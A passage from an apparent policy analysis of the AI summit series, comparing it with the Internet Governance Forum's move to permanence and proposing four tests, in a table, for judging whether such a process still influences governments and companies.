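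Some of the forum's supporters think it gave up too much to become permanent. The Internet Governance Project's *WSIS+20 The UN Swallows the IGF* (2025) argues that the decision brought a forum run largely by non-governmental groups inside the UN bureaucracy. The project had wanted the forum to become both permanent and independent. Some governments had wanted a separate forum for governments only, but settled for a dialogue among governments within the IGF. Zeng's process would probably face the same trade-off, since the organisation that guarantees its future is likely to want some control over it.

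The April experts' proposal for "policy labs" would suit AI particularly well. These small groups would examine an emerging issue for a trial year and continue only if they proved useful. An AI process could similarly put a two-year sunset clause on each working group while keeping the secretariat and the annual meeting permanent. New governments would then get regular chances to end particular projects without having to close the whole body.

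### Telling a living process from a zombie

Making a body permanent also removes an occasion to close it if it stops being useful. The IGF's 2025 meeting drew over 9,000 participants, but the forum's influence is hard to establish. In DESA's 2009 consultation, many participants said its contribution to public policy was difficult to assess and appeared weak, and in 2026 the experts were still asking for clear measures of its effectiveness. An AI process needs such measures from the start, because if governments choose them only when a renewal is due, each will pick those that support the outcome it already wants.

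Four tests would help to tell a living process from a zombie organisation, and an outsider could check all of them.

| Test | Evidence of life | AI summit series by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments tracked | A public list, kept by someone other than those who made the promises, shows what each has done | Weak: private groups check, but the summits have no official list |
| Decisions changed | A government or company did something it had not planned to do | Strong for Seoul, much harder to show for Paris and New Delhi |
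| Senior attendance | The people who come can commit their governments or companies | Mixed: leaders came to New Delhi, but Geneva will mainly invite ministers |
| Work continued after a change of government | Staff, money or results still come from a member whose government has changed | Good for Britain and South Korea, poor for the United States |

The test of whether a process changed decisions is the most informative but the hardest to apply, because a company may have planned to act anyway. Timing can help show influence, since the cluster of new company safety frameworks around the Paris deadline is difficult to explain without the summit. A process's most valuable effect might also be to prevent something, which would leave no visible change.

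Attendance is the least reliable of the four tests, as Vance's visit to Paris showed. A fall in the rank of attendees should count as a warning only if it lasts for several meetings and results on the other tests also worsen.

Most of the work that continued after elections took place outside the summits, in the institute network and the International AI Safety Report. Both began at or around the summits, so the series deserves some credit for them, but they could now continue without it. The summits' biggest weakness is poor tracking of commitments, which is also the easiest to fix. Before June 2027, the Swiss organisers could publish what the 20 companies promised in Seoul and what each has done since.
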